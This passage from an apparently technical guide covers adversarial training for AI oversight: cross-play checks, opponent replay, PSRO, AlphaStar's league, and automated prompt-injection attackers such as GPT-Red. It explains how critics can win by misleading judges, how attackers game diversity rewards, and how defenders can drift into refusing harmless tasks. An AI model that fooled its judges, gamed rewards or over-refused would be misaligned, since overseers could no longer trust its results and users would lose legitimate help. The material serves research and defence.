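A developer can also use questions with known answers to find out where the judge stops being useful. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model challenged another's answers to graduate-level science questions. Answers that the challenger accepted without revision were right 84% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the rest. On a harder test, with weaker pairs of models, this difference disappeared or reversed. If the difference disappears on questions easier than the learner's real work, a lack of successful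 objections to that work is very weak evidence that it is correct. Even if the difference persists up to the hardest questions with known answers, any conclusion about harder questions is still an extrapolation.

### Blind spots that old and new adversaries share

A new adversary usually starts from the same base model as the old one and is trained the same way, so it may miss the same errors. Using a more capable model may not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

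It is less clear whether a model from another company would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap between the errors of models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first result comes from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the second from judgements about which response is better. Changing providers may therefore be more useful for the adversary than for the judge, but neither study tested adversaries trained to find errors.

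Shared blind spots also distort estimates of how many errors remain. Suppose two critics review the same 1,000 solutions. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 24 in common, for 46 in total. The first critic found 24 of the second's 30 errors, which suggests that it finds 80% of all errors, provided the two miss errors independently. Its 40 errors would then put the total at 50, with four still to find. But if neither critic can recognise a certain kind of error, the estimate leaves out every error of that kind, and the critics' agreement makes it look more reliable than it is.

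Using different kinds of tester should help more than using many copies of one. *FightLadder* (2024), a study of fighting games, used both people and trained programs to look for weaknesses in its players. A tester that can run code may find errors that a critic misses by only reading it. The starting point can matter too. Tseng and colleagues found their ring-free attack by starting from an early checkpoint, before the adversary had fully specialised, but another adversary with the same starting point went back to rings.

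None of this fully answers the objection. A developer can show that several quite different testers have failed and how well each one finds known flaws, but can't show that every possible tester would fail.

### From a reading to the next test

| Reading | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The newest adversary loses to old learners as well as the newest | The adversary has lost skill | Compare it with older adversaries on planted errors |
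| An old adversary beats the newest learner | The learner has lost a defence, perhaps through cycling | Play that adversary against the learners in between |
| The adversary identifies planted errors but loses the rounds | The judge rejects valid objections | Audit the judge on incorrect work |
| The adversary often wins against correct work | The adversary is misleading the judge | Have people check the reasons behind its wins |
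| The adversary keeps winning while its attacks grow alike | Narrowing | Train a fresh adversary and compare its attacks |
| A small classifier can tell helpful from sneaky solutions | The verifier may be judging style | Test the verifier on wrong solutions in the helpful style |
| The adversary finds planted errors but misses real ones | A blind spot, or planted errors that are too easy | Train a fresh adversary, then try a different kind of tester |
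| A fresh adversary soon wins | The signal is stale | Check its wins with a second judge and sort them by type |
| A fresh adversary never wins | The learner is sound, or the adversary had no signal to learn from | Train the same adversary against a learner with a known flaw |

In a hypothetical training run, a solver writes programs and a critic objects to them. After 6,000 training steps, the critic's success rate has fallen from 38% to 2%, and the developer wants to know whether the solver is finished.

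The cross-play matrix looks good. The newest critic still wins 36% of its rounds against the first solver, and no old critic wins more than 3% against the newest solver. The critic also identifies 82% of the bugs that programmers insert into the solver's programs, which is reassuring.

The developer then audits 1,000 of the solver's latest programs by running each through a long series of tests. Ninety are wrong. The critic identified the bug in only 12 of these, and the judge upheld 11 of its objections. The judge also upheld false objections to nine correct programs, so the critic won 20 times in total, which is the 2% in the log. The solver's real error rate is 9%, and nearly half of the critic's wins are false.

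Because the critic finds planted errors but misses real ones, the developer next trains a fresh critic from the original model against the frozen solver. It identifies 15 of the 90 bugs. The same training against the first solver produces a critic that wins 35% of its rounds, so the training method works. Most of the remaining bugs appear only with very large inputs, and both critics read the programs without running them. A third critic, which can run the programs, identifies 71 of the 90 bugs. The developer resumes training with that critic and adds the nine correct programs to the judge's audit set.

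## Keeping past opponents in training

If an old adversary beats the newest learner, the obvious remedy is to put that adversary back into training. Playing some rounds against saved adversaries rewards the learner for keeping defences that its current opponent doesn't test. It also makes training less likely to cycle through the same strategies, since a new strategy has to do well against the old opponents as well as the latest one.

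An adversarial critic that sees only the newest solver's work can forget how to spot errors that the solver made earlier and may make again. Replaying old solutions to the critic keeps that skill in use.

### Fictitious play

In 1951, the mathematician George Brown proposed a rule of this kind called *fictitious play*. In each round, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far and plays the best response to those frequencies.

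Suppose two players follow this rule in rock-paper-scissors. Both start with rock, and if two moves are equally good, they switch to the one they haven't just played. They will always make the same move, so one record is enough for both.

| Round | Move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best response to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | Paper or scissors |
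| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | Scissors or rock |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | Rock |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | Rock |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | Rock or paper |

From here on, the players always make each move three times in a row, so their average play settles towards an equal mix of the three moves. After 300 rounds they have played 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors. No opponent can gain more than 1/300 of a point per round, on average, against someone who draws moves at random from that record. But the players themselves keep cycling, so an opponent who knew the pattern would beat them every time.

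A player who answers only the latest move also plays each move a third of the time, but this matches the equilibrium only because a win is worth the same with any move. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium is paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Answering the latest move still produces thirds, and an opponent who always plays rock gains a third of a point per round on average against that mixture. Under fictitious play, the player's average mixture converges to the new equilibrium.

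Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in this way in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Later proofs cover some other classes of game, but not all. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play cycles and the averages never converge.

Oversight training fits Robinson's theorem poorly. Extra rewards, such as one for answering harmless requests, often make the game non-zero-sum, and no training run finds exact best responses. The theorem also covers only the average of the strategies played over training, so a developer would have to answer each user with a randomly chosen checkpoint to benefit from it. Developers normally release a single checkpoint.

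Neural networks can still approximate the procedure. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) describes the usual method, which saves a copy of the opponent after each round of training. Before every game, the program picks one of the copies, each with equal probability, and uses it for the whole game. The learner therefore trains against something close to the opponent's average play.

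### Halls of fame

Researchers who evolved competing programs had a similar idea. In the 1990s, Rosin and Belew introduced the *hall of fame*, which keeps the best adversary of every generation and has learners face these champions as well as the current adversaries (Casas, 2015, *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*).

Keeping past opponents in training has a mixed record. Simione and Nolfi describe a 1998 experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved against every member of an archive of past opponents. The robots got better against the archived opponents but ended up less effective than robots evolved without an archive. One possible reason, Casas reports, is that a growing archive gives more and more weight to past opponents and leaves less pressure to deal with current ones.

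*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods on a similar task, with ten runs each and the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps. One method drew ten opponents at random from a plain archive. Another had no archive and used the filter from Simione and Nolfi's experiment, which discards changes that help only against the training opponents. The champions from each method then played the champions from all four, with matches scored from 0 to 1.

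| | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Plain archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Filter without an archive | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The other two methods used more elaborate archives and scored in between. All four made global progress in the long run, but only the filter avoided setbacks. Every run used an archive or a filter, so the comparison doesn't show whether a plain archive is better than nothing. But it strengthens the case for rejecting updates that do badly against held-out opponents.

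An archive doesn't ensure variety either. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, every robot faced ten opponents drawn from a hall of fame. When the predators evolved for success alone, 23 of 30 runs still converged on one kind of behaviour, chasing the prey at full speed. Other behaviours, such as waiting by a wall and rushing at passing prey, worked about as well, but only one run explored them.

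### Old images and averaged weights

GAN researchers adopted both ideas in 2016. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained one network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look like photographs, and a discriminator to distinguish the refined pictures from real photographs. They wanted to use the refined pictures to train a program to estimate where a person is looking. If the discriminator saw only the latest pictures, it could stop detecting old flaws, and the refining network could reintroduce them.

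They therefore stored refined pictures in a buffer and took half of the discriminator's fakes from it. With the buffer, the gaze estimates were off by 7.8 degrees on average. Without it, adversarial training increased the error to 12.2 degrees, from the 11.2 degrees they got by training on the unrefined pictures.

After each step, new pictures replaced a random part of the buffer. This favours recent pictures automatically. If each step replaces 1% of the buffer, half the pictures from any given step are gone after about 69 more steps.

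*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* keeps a memory of weights instead of outputs. Its *historical averaging* adds a term to each player's cost,

‖θ − (1/t) · Σ θ[i]‖²,

where θ stands for the player's current weights, θ[i] for its weights at step i, and the sum runs over all t steps so far. The cost grows as a player moves away from its own past average. In the product game, where x and y circle around zero, their averages stay near zero, so the extra cost pulls both players inwards. The method found the equilibrium in similar small games where ordinary training went round in long orbits.

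The value of historical averaging for images is less clear. The paper left it out of the main model and used it to compensate for missing labels in the training data. With it, the GAN could still generate some recognisable objects, and without it the images were considerably worse. But averaging could not make up for removing the feature that lets the discriminator compare several samples at once, so it seems to be a poor defence against collapse.

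### Which versions to draw

The most informative test of rules for sampling opponents is *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated bodies to compete in physical games. In a race between two four-legged "ants", training against the latest opponent let one side get ahead early, and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions of the opponent was more stable, presumably because the weaker side could still win some rounds.

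They then trained sumo wrestlers under four sampling rules and had them fight each other. The table gives each wrestler's average win rate against the other three. Draws were possible.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| The newest fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| The newest half | 63% | 36% |
| The whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version of the opponent gave the lowest win rate for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best rule for choosing opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing, whereas an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a fair opponent. The humanoid trained against the whole history lost 54% of its fights, about as many as the one trained only against the latest version.

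OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the 20% was meant to stop the program from forgetting how to play against varied opponents. Each of the N past versions has a score q, and the program draws version i with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). If the current program beats that version, the score changes to

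q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i).

If the past version wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by p_i corrects for how often each version plays, so the rate at which a version's score falls depends only on the share of its games it loses. Versions that always lose gradually become rare. The program played mostly recent versions when it was improving quickly, and also played much older ones when it was improving slowly. A developer could therefore monitor this distribution for warning signs with little effort. If very old opponents remain common late in a run, the learner may be improving slowly or going in circles, and a cross-play matrix could show which.

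The program's success is not much evidence for 20% in particular, because so much else went into it.

Two newer studies show how the choice of test affects the result. *Syllabus* (2024) compared training against only the latest version of the opponent with two ways of sampling past versions in a laser-tag game. It found no difference in win rate against an opponent that acts at random, but such an opponent can't exploit a forgotten defence. The run also saved a version only once every 800 updates, over 4,000 updates in total, so there were few past versions to sample.

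McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, used a stricter test in a simple fighting game. They trained five players by each of four methods, then trained fresh opponents against all the frozen players. One method drew training opponents from stored past versions, favouring those the current player lost to. Its players came out ahead of those from every other method in direct matches, but they were not significantly less exploitable by the fresh opponents than players trained by ordinary self-play. Another method, which kept a player's weights close to a moving average of their past values, also beat ordinary self-play in direct matches, but the fresh opponents won most against it.

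The study had five players per method and did little tuning, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, its result is a reason to be careful with Bansal and colleagues' table, which contains only direct matches between their own wrestlers.

### Three choices

A developer first has to decide whether to store old outputs or old models. Outputs take little storage and are enough when the opponent's move doesn't depend on the learner's. A verifier can train on old solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues' verifier does, and a defender can train on old attack prompts. A critic's output depends on the new solution, so replaying an old critic means running its old weights. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 28 gigabytes, and fifty take 1.4 terabytes. Switching between checkpoints also takes time.

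Another drawback of stored attacks is that the learner can memorise them. An old attacker can write new prompts in its old style, so it is a better test of whether the defence still works.

Only the opponent should be an old version; the learner still needs to train on its own recent moves. In the Dota project, training slowed significantly when the data came from a version of the program about eight updates old.

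The second choice is how to divide the rounds among past opponents. Suppose a run has saved four opponents, one per round of training.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Newest half only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weights that double each round | 1/15 | 2/15 | 4/15 | 8/15 |

In the last row, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 15. The newest opponent always gets slightly more than half of the total. After ten rounds, the first opponent's share is 1 in 1,023, compared with 1 in 10 under equal weights. Equal weights come closest to fictitious play, but they give the newest opponent a smaller share each round. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses a setting to control this balance, with higher values favouring the latest opponent and lower ones favouring variety.

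The third choice is how much of the training to give to past opponents. The share has to be large enough that a general defender wins more often than a specialised one. Suppose a specialist wins 90% of rounds against the newest attacker but only 20% against an old one, while a generalist wins 80% and 70%. If a share s of the rounds goes to the old attacker, the specialist's average is 0.9 − 0.7s and the generalist's is 0.8 − 0.1s. The generalist does better only when s is above one sixth, or about 17%.

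A 20% share would therefore be enough here, as long as all of it goes to that attacker. If ten old attackers split it equally and the other nine resemble the newest one, the dangerous attacker gets only 2%, and training again favours the specialist. A large archive can make the share of the one opponent that matters too small, which is the main argument for giving a larger share to opponents that still win.

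### When old opponents don't help

Old opponents may be too weak. If the learner beats an old critic every time, those rounds give GRPO no training signal. The signal returns if the learner forgets something and the critic starts winning again, so it is still worth keeping a small number of these rounds.

The archive may also lack the opponent that the learner needs. Its members usually all descend from one training run, so they can miss the same strategies. Replay helps a learner keep beating old opponents, but in the nine-round Go contest, KataGo usually did that without replay. Its problem was a new attack, so replaying the earlier adversaries would probably have added little.

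Old opponents can also become outdated when the task changes. OpenAI Five's developers changed the program or its game over twenty times during training. They warn that their ratings are biased against early versions, which had to play in the final version of the game. In an oversight scheme, the solver might start using new tools or writing much longer answers. An old critic may then lose because it can't read the new format, so its losses wouldn't show whether the solver has kept its old skills. The developer can briefly retrain the old critics on the new format or drop them.

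These comparisons come from games, robots and images, so it is uncertain how well they carry over to language models. Language models start with many skills, and a KL penalty limits how far they drift, so they may forget less in a short run. But old attackers could still be useful for the variety of their attacks, a reason that hardly applies to the humanoids. In Tava's co-trained run, the attacks were much more varied halfway through than at the end, though they succeeded less often. Adding the earlier attacker to the later rounds would have given the defender a wider range of attacks, many of them still effective against at least the original model.

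A developer could test this by training three defenders from the same model for the same number of rounds. One would face only the newest attacker, one would spend 20% of its rounds on equally weighted past attackers, and one would spend the same share on mostly recent ones. The comparison should include a new attacker trained against each frozen defender, because testing only against saved attackers would favour the defenders that had practised on them.

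## Training against a varied population

Opponents saved from one training run tend to miss the same errors, and replaying them can't fix that. A developer can instead train against opponents that differ from the start. Ten copies of one critic give a solver more objections, but mostly to the same kinds of error. A critic that checks arithmetic and another that looks for missing cases give the solver an incentive to fix both kinds of error.

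Variety among the defenders helps the adversary too. An adversary that meets several defenders with different weaknesses has to find out what works on each, whereas it could keep beating a single defender with the same attack.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much players come to depend on one training partner. They trained pairs of players at laser tag in several runs that differed only in their random seed, then paired players from different runs. On the smallest map, two players scored 30.44 points between them if they had trained together and 20.03 if they hadn't, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map the loss was 71.7%. Players lost almost nothing in two other games, where they had little need to react to each other.

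### Building up two populations

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy is *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. A policy is a player's whole way of playing, in practice a saved network, and an oracle is a procedure that finds a best response. With attackers and defenders, it works like this:

1. Every saved attacker plays every saved defender, and the results go into a payoff table.
2. A solver uses the table to choose a mixture for each side, meaning a probability for each saved player.
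3. A new attacker trains against defenders drawn from their mixture, and a new defender trains against attackers drawn from theirs.
4. The two new players join the populations, and the steps repeat.

For example, two attackers might have these success rates against two defenders:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Attacker 2 | 20% | 50% |

At equilibrium, each defender plays half the rounds, so each attacker succeeds 35% of the time. Attacker 1 plays three eighths of the rounds and attacker 2 plays five eighths, so attacks also succeed 35% of the time against each defender. The next attacker trains against an even mix of the two defenders. If it succeeds 55% of the time, it can do something the first two attackers can't. If neither a new attacker nor a new defender can improve on 35%, and training does find best responses, the two mixtures are an equilibrium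 of the whole game.

Several older methods differ only in the mixture they use. Equal weights on all past opponents give fictitious play, and all the weight on the newest gives ordinary training against the latest version. Equilibrium weights give double oracle, which uses few rounds on opponents that no longer matter. But a new player may then never meet a strategy that the equilibrium leaves out, so Lanctot and colleagues guarantee every saved player a minimum share. In a simple poker game, they got the lowest exploitability when each of the n saved players had at least 0.4/n of the rounds.

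In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO with exact best responses eventually reaches an equilibrium, though it may have to add every strategy first. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper, then scissors, and only then contains the equilibrium. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantee does not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover many oversight schemes. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), new players don't have to be best responses, as long as novel ones keep being added. Narrowing breaks this condition, because if each new attacker repeats an old one, the population grows without getting closer to equilibrium.

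With 20 players on each side and 200 rounds per pairing, filling the payoff table takes 80,000 rounds, and adding one more player to each side takes another 8,200. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the part of the method that takes the most computing. Lanctot and colleagues also built a version that needs no table and trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, with each level learning to beat a mixture of the levels up to its own. On the largest laser-tag map, most of the benefit came from the first few levels. The loss from swapping partners fell from 71.7% to 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

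These figures are for a player that draws a network from its mixture at the start of each game. On the two smaller maps, the top-level network alone lost about three times as much as the mixture, so releasing a single checkpoint gives up part of the benefit.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, against opponents with different roles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls this population a league. The league contained frozen copies of earlier players and 12 players that were still learning.

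| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and past players | Mostly the current main agents | All past players |
| Purpose | To beat everyone | To find weaknesses in the main agents | To find weaknesses that the whole league shares |
| Reset | Never | After each saved copy | After a quarter of saved copies |

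An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. A frozen copy of it joins the league once it wins more than 70% of its games against its targets, or when its time runs out. The exploiter then restarts from a network trained to imitate human games, so that it looks for a new strategy instead of refining its last one. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games plays some of them against earlier versions of the main agents, which are easier to beat.

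Main agents play 35% of their games against themselves and 50% against past players. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and against old main agents that they can no longer beat.

*Prioritised sampling* decides which past players they meet. If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, the opponent's weight is

(1 − x)^p,

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. A second rule, x(1 − x), favours opponents near the learner's own level, and the league uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling. With p = 2, three opponents would get these weights and shares:

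| Learner's win rate | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The squared rule keeps selecting a rare but dangerous opponent even when the archive is large. But it stops selecting any opponent that the learner always beats, so the league has to keep measuring win rates in case the learner starts losing to that opponent again.

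For language models trained with GRPO, x(1 − x) may be the safer choice. It equals the variance of a win-or-lose result, so it favours opponents that produce groups with both wins and losses. The squared rule gives the most weight to an opponent that wins every round and so provides no signal. It would also favour a critic that wins by misleading the judge, so a developer who uses it should audit the wins of the opponents with the most weight.

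Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map and one of the game's three races.

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

Population performance is the expected result when the league's best mixture of players meets the best mixture from another league. It is low if other players can easily exploit the league, and it rose far more than the ratings did. Similarly, adding prioritised sampling of past players to self-play raised the rating only from 1519 to 1540, but it raised the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, from 46% to 71%. A developer who looked only at ratings would have concluded that the past players added little.

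The comparison may favour set-ups that resemble a full league, because 40 of the 57 opponents behind the ratings came from one. Vinyals and colleagues say that human data was critical. All the players started by imitating human games and were penalised for moving away from them, so much of the league's variety came from people. A developer without a similar collection of varied play might gain less from exploiters.

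Training with the full league put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its opponents didn't know what they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches don't show how well someone could exploit it after playing it repeatedly. As KataGo's defeats showed, a program can be far stronger than people and still lose to an opponent trained against it.

### One attacker and many defenders

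OpenAI described a similar approach for language models in *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026. GPT-Red is an attacker that looks for *prompt injections*, instructions placed in text that an AI agent reads in the hope that it will obey them. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, one of several defenders, a piece of text that the attacker may change, and a goal for the attack.
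2. The attacker tries out drafts on that defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks give the attack a reward of zero if it breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns reward if it resists and finishes the task. Both then learn from the result.

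In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI says that training against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, led the attacker to look for each defender's weakness. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the collapse happened or how much variety the extra defenders restored.

OpenAI also trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Some of these attacks did not transfer, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each defender. That is plausible, but an attack can also fail to transfer because the other defender is stronger. A comparison with an attacker trained on a single defender would have made the result more informative.

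The strength of the defenders may explain part of the benefit. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against one fixed model at a time and found that training against a relatively strong model produced attacks that worked better on unfamiliar models. OpenAI's population included its most robust models, so its results don't show how much several weak defenders would help.

In a separate self-play run, OpenAI compared checkpoints of the attacker with checkpoints of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, and early attackers did badly, so there was no sign that the attacker was forgetting or cycling through the same strategies. OpenAI also reports, without showing the results, that attackers trained without an adapting defender were good mainly against the model they had trained on and were more likely to collapse. It does show that defenders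 improved fastest and ended up most robust when their attacker was learning too.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It used the weaker half of the attacks for training and held out the stronger half for testing, along with some sets of tasks and all of agentic coding. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks, and 89% on the test where it did best.

The figures are much better where GPT-Red itself was the opponent. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes in the user's own message. But GPT-Red helped to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model's results against an attacker it trained with have often been too optimistic. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a 2025 collection written by people, although they had written those attacks for earlier models and couldn't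 adapt them.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. It found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, while people had succeeded in 13%. OpenAI acknowledges that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. OpenAI also built the attacker and the defenders and ran the tests itself, so the most useful further evidence would be a test with a new attacker from another group.

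### Rewarding the adversary for new attacks

A developer can also reward variety directly. But according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce many novel attacks that don't work. A simple novelty bonus makes the second problem worse because it also rewards novel attacks that fail.

*Quality-diversity search* avoids this by keeping the best attack of each kind. The designer makes a grid with one cell for each kind, and a new attack competes only with the attack already in its cell. An unusual attack that works half the time therefore survives, even if a common one works more often. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) uses such a grid to measure coverage, with 9 categories of risk and 12 strategies. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and strategy. They filled more than 95 of the 108 cells in one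 of its two settings and more than 65 in the other.

A full grid shows only that the attacker has covered the strategies its designer listed. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that studies of attack variety each use their own list of strategies, so their coverage figures are hard to compare.

Developers can measure differences between texts instead of writing a list, but an attacker can score well on such a measure without finding anything new. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) examined two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, whose training already encourages variety. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could earn its diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

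He and colleagues ran both attackers on 560 tasks and trained defenders on the attacks that worked. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The defenders were then tested against three attacks not used in their training. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Defender and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
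|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation of good answers | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good answers | 6 | 5 |

The attacker with more successes produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the differences is larger than two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that simple attacks had already broken the 40 tasks on an unprotected model. The results are fairly weak evidence that extra attacks do harm, but they show that breaking twice as many tasks in training need not give any extra protection. *AutoPI* cites a similar case, in which adding attacks that clustered on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

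He and colleagues reward differences in how attacks work. A language model describes the method behind each successful attack, leaving out details of the task. A program then breaks these descriptions down into a small dictionary of common strategies. For each new attack, another model grades how completely the dictionary explains it, on a scale E that runs from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

success × (1 − E),

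where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack with E = 0.9 earns 0.1, one with E = 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing, however strange it is. The program rebuilds the dictionary regularly and keeps the old strategies in it. Without rebuilding, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for ever, and if the dictionary forgot old strategies, the attacker could go back to them.

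With this reward, the attacker's dictionary explained a separate set of attacks about three times as well as RL-Hammer's did for Qwen3-4B (0.60 against 0.20), and about twice as well for Llama-8B. The defenders that He and colleagues trained with the full method lost at most 10% of the 40 tasks to attackers that kept adapting. The variety reward can't account for all of this result, since they also changed how the defenders learn. The approach also depends on the grader, and an attacker that trains against the grader for long enough might learn to make old strategies look new.

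Many researchers who use PSRO have judged a new player's novelty by its results against the current opponents. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, prove that greater variety in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower exploitability. Suppose all the saved attackers succeed 60% of the time against each of two defenders. A new attacker that does equally well against the first defender but never beats the second adds variety, but is simply worse, so a bonus for variety can reward losing. This measure also misses real differences, because two attackers with the same success rates may be exploiting different weaknesses.

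Yao and colleagues instead reward a player for making choices that no mixture of the saved players would make. As the population grows this way, its best mixture can't become more exploitable, though it may not become less exploitable either. In their games, the method found significantly less exploitable players. But a language model could earn the same reward by rewording an old attack, since that also counts as making different choices.

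### Measuring useful variety

Replaying attacks that worked on one defender against other defenders takes little compute and helps tell whether an adversary has found several weaknesses. In this invented example, each row contains the attacks that worked on one defender, and the columns show how often they succeed when replayed against each defender.

| Attacks found against | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C |
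|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 80% | 75% | 10% |
| Defender B | 70% | 80% | 5% |
| Defender C | 75% | 70% | 80% |

Attacks found against C also work on A and B, but attacks found against A and B rarely work on C, so C may be harder to beat. If the attacker had specialised by finding a separate weakness in C, attacks would fail to transfer in both directions. The average transfer rate of 51% doesn't show this difference, so it is better to look at the whole table.

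An attack that works against every defender can still be useful for training, since the defenders may all share a serious weakness. A second attack adds little if learning to resist the first already protects against it. To test this, a developer can sort successful attacks into groups, train a copy of the defender on one group, and try the others on that copy. If a second group's success rate falls from 60% to 10%, the two groups probably exploit the same weakness. If it falls only to 55%, the defender still has more to learn from the second group.

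The copy also needs a test on harmless tasks, in case it has simply learned to refuse. When He and colleagues trained Llama-8B by imitation, the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 40% to about 16%, so its good results against attacks are partly misleading.

### Shared blind spots and cost

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its defenders were all OpenAI models. Models from one family may share blind spots. If all the defenders have the same weakness, an attacker can go back to using one attack on everything, however many defenders there are. Training can at least repair that weakness, because the attacker has found it. A kind of attack that the attacker never tries is a worse problem. Adding defenders from the same family probably won't help with it, and it won't show up in the transfer table.

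An adversary built on another company's model may have different blind spots, but which models it trained against also matters. The security company Gray Swan tested a new model with an attacker that had trained against Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing the results across models. An attacker can look weak just because it trained against a different model family. Some developers may prefer to keep one family out of training and use it only for tests.

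Training opponents takes a lot of computing power. Nine of AlphaStar's 12 learning players were exploiters, and each player trained on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, so three quarters of the computing power went to opponents whose only purpose was to improve the main agents. The ablations don't show whether main agents alone would have done as well with four times as much training. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. That makes sense for a company that can reuse the attacker on each new model, but hardly for a single small run.

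Frozen defenders take much less compute than trained exploiters because they only need to run, not learn. A developer can begin with three or four existing models from different families. With GRPO, all the attempts in a group should face the same defender. Otherwise, an attack may get a positive advantage only because it faced a weak one. Trained exploiters are worth the extra compute mainly if a fresh adversary can still beat the learner quickly after the learner has trained against the frozen defenders.

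## Handicapping the stronger side

Extra opponents don't help a learner that loses every round to all of them. A developer can instead hold the stronger side back until it loses some rounds, so that both sides can learn again. Such a *handicap* can limit a player's strength, its reward, the information it sees or the speed at which it learns.

### Rewarding adversaries that sometimes lose

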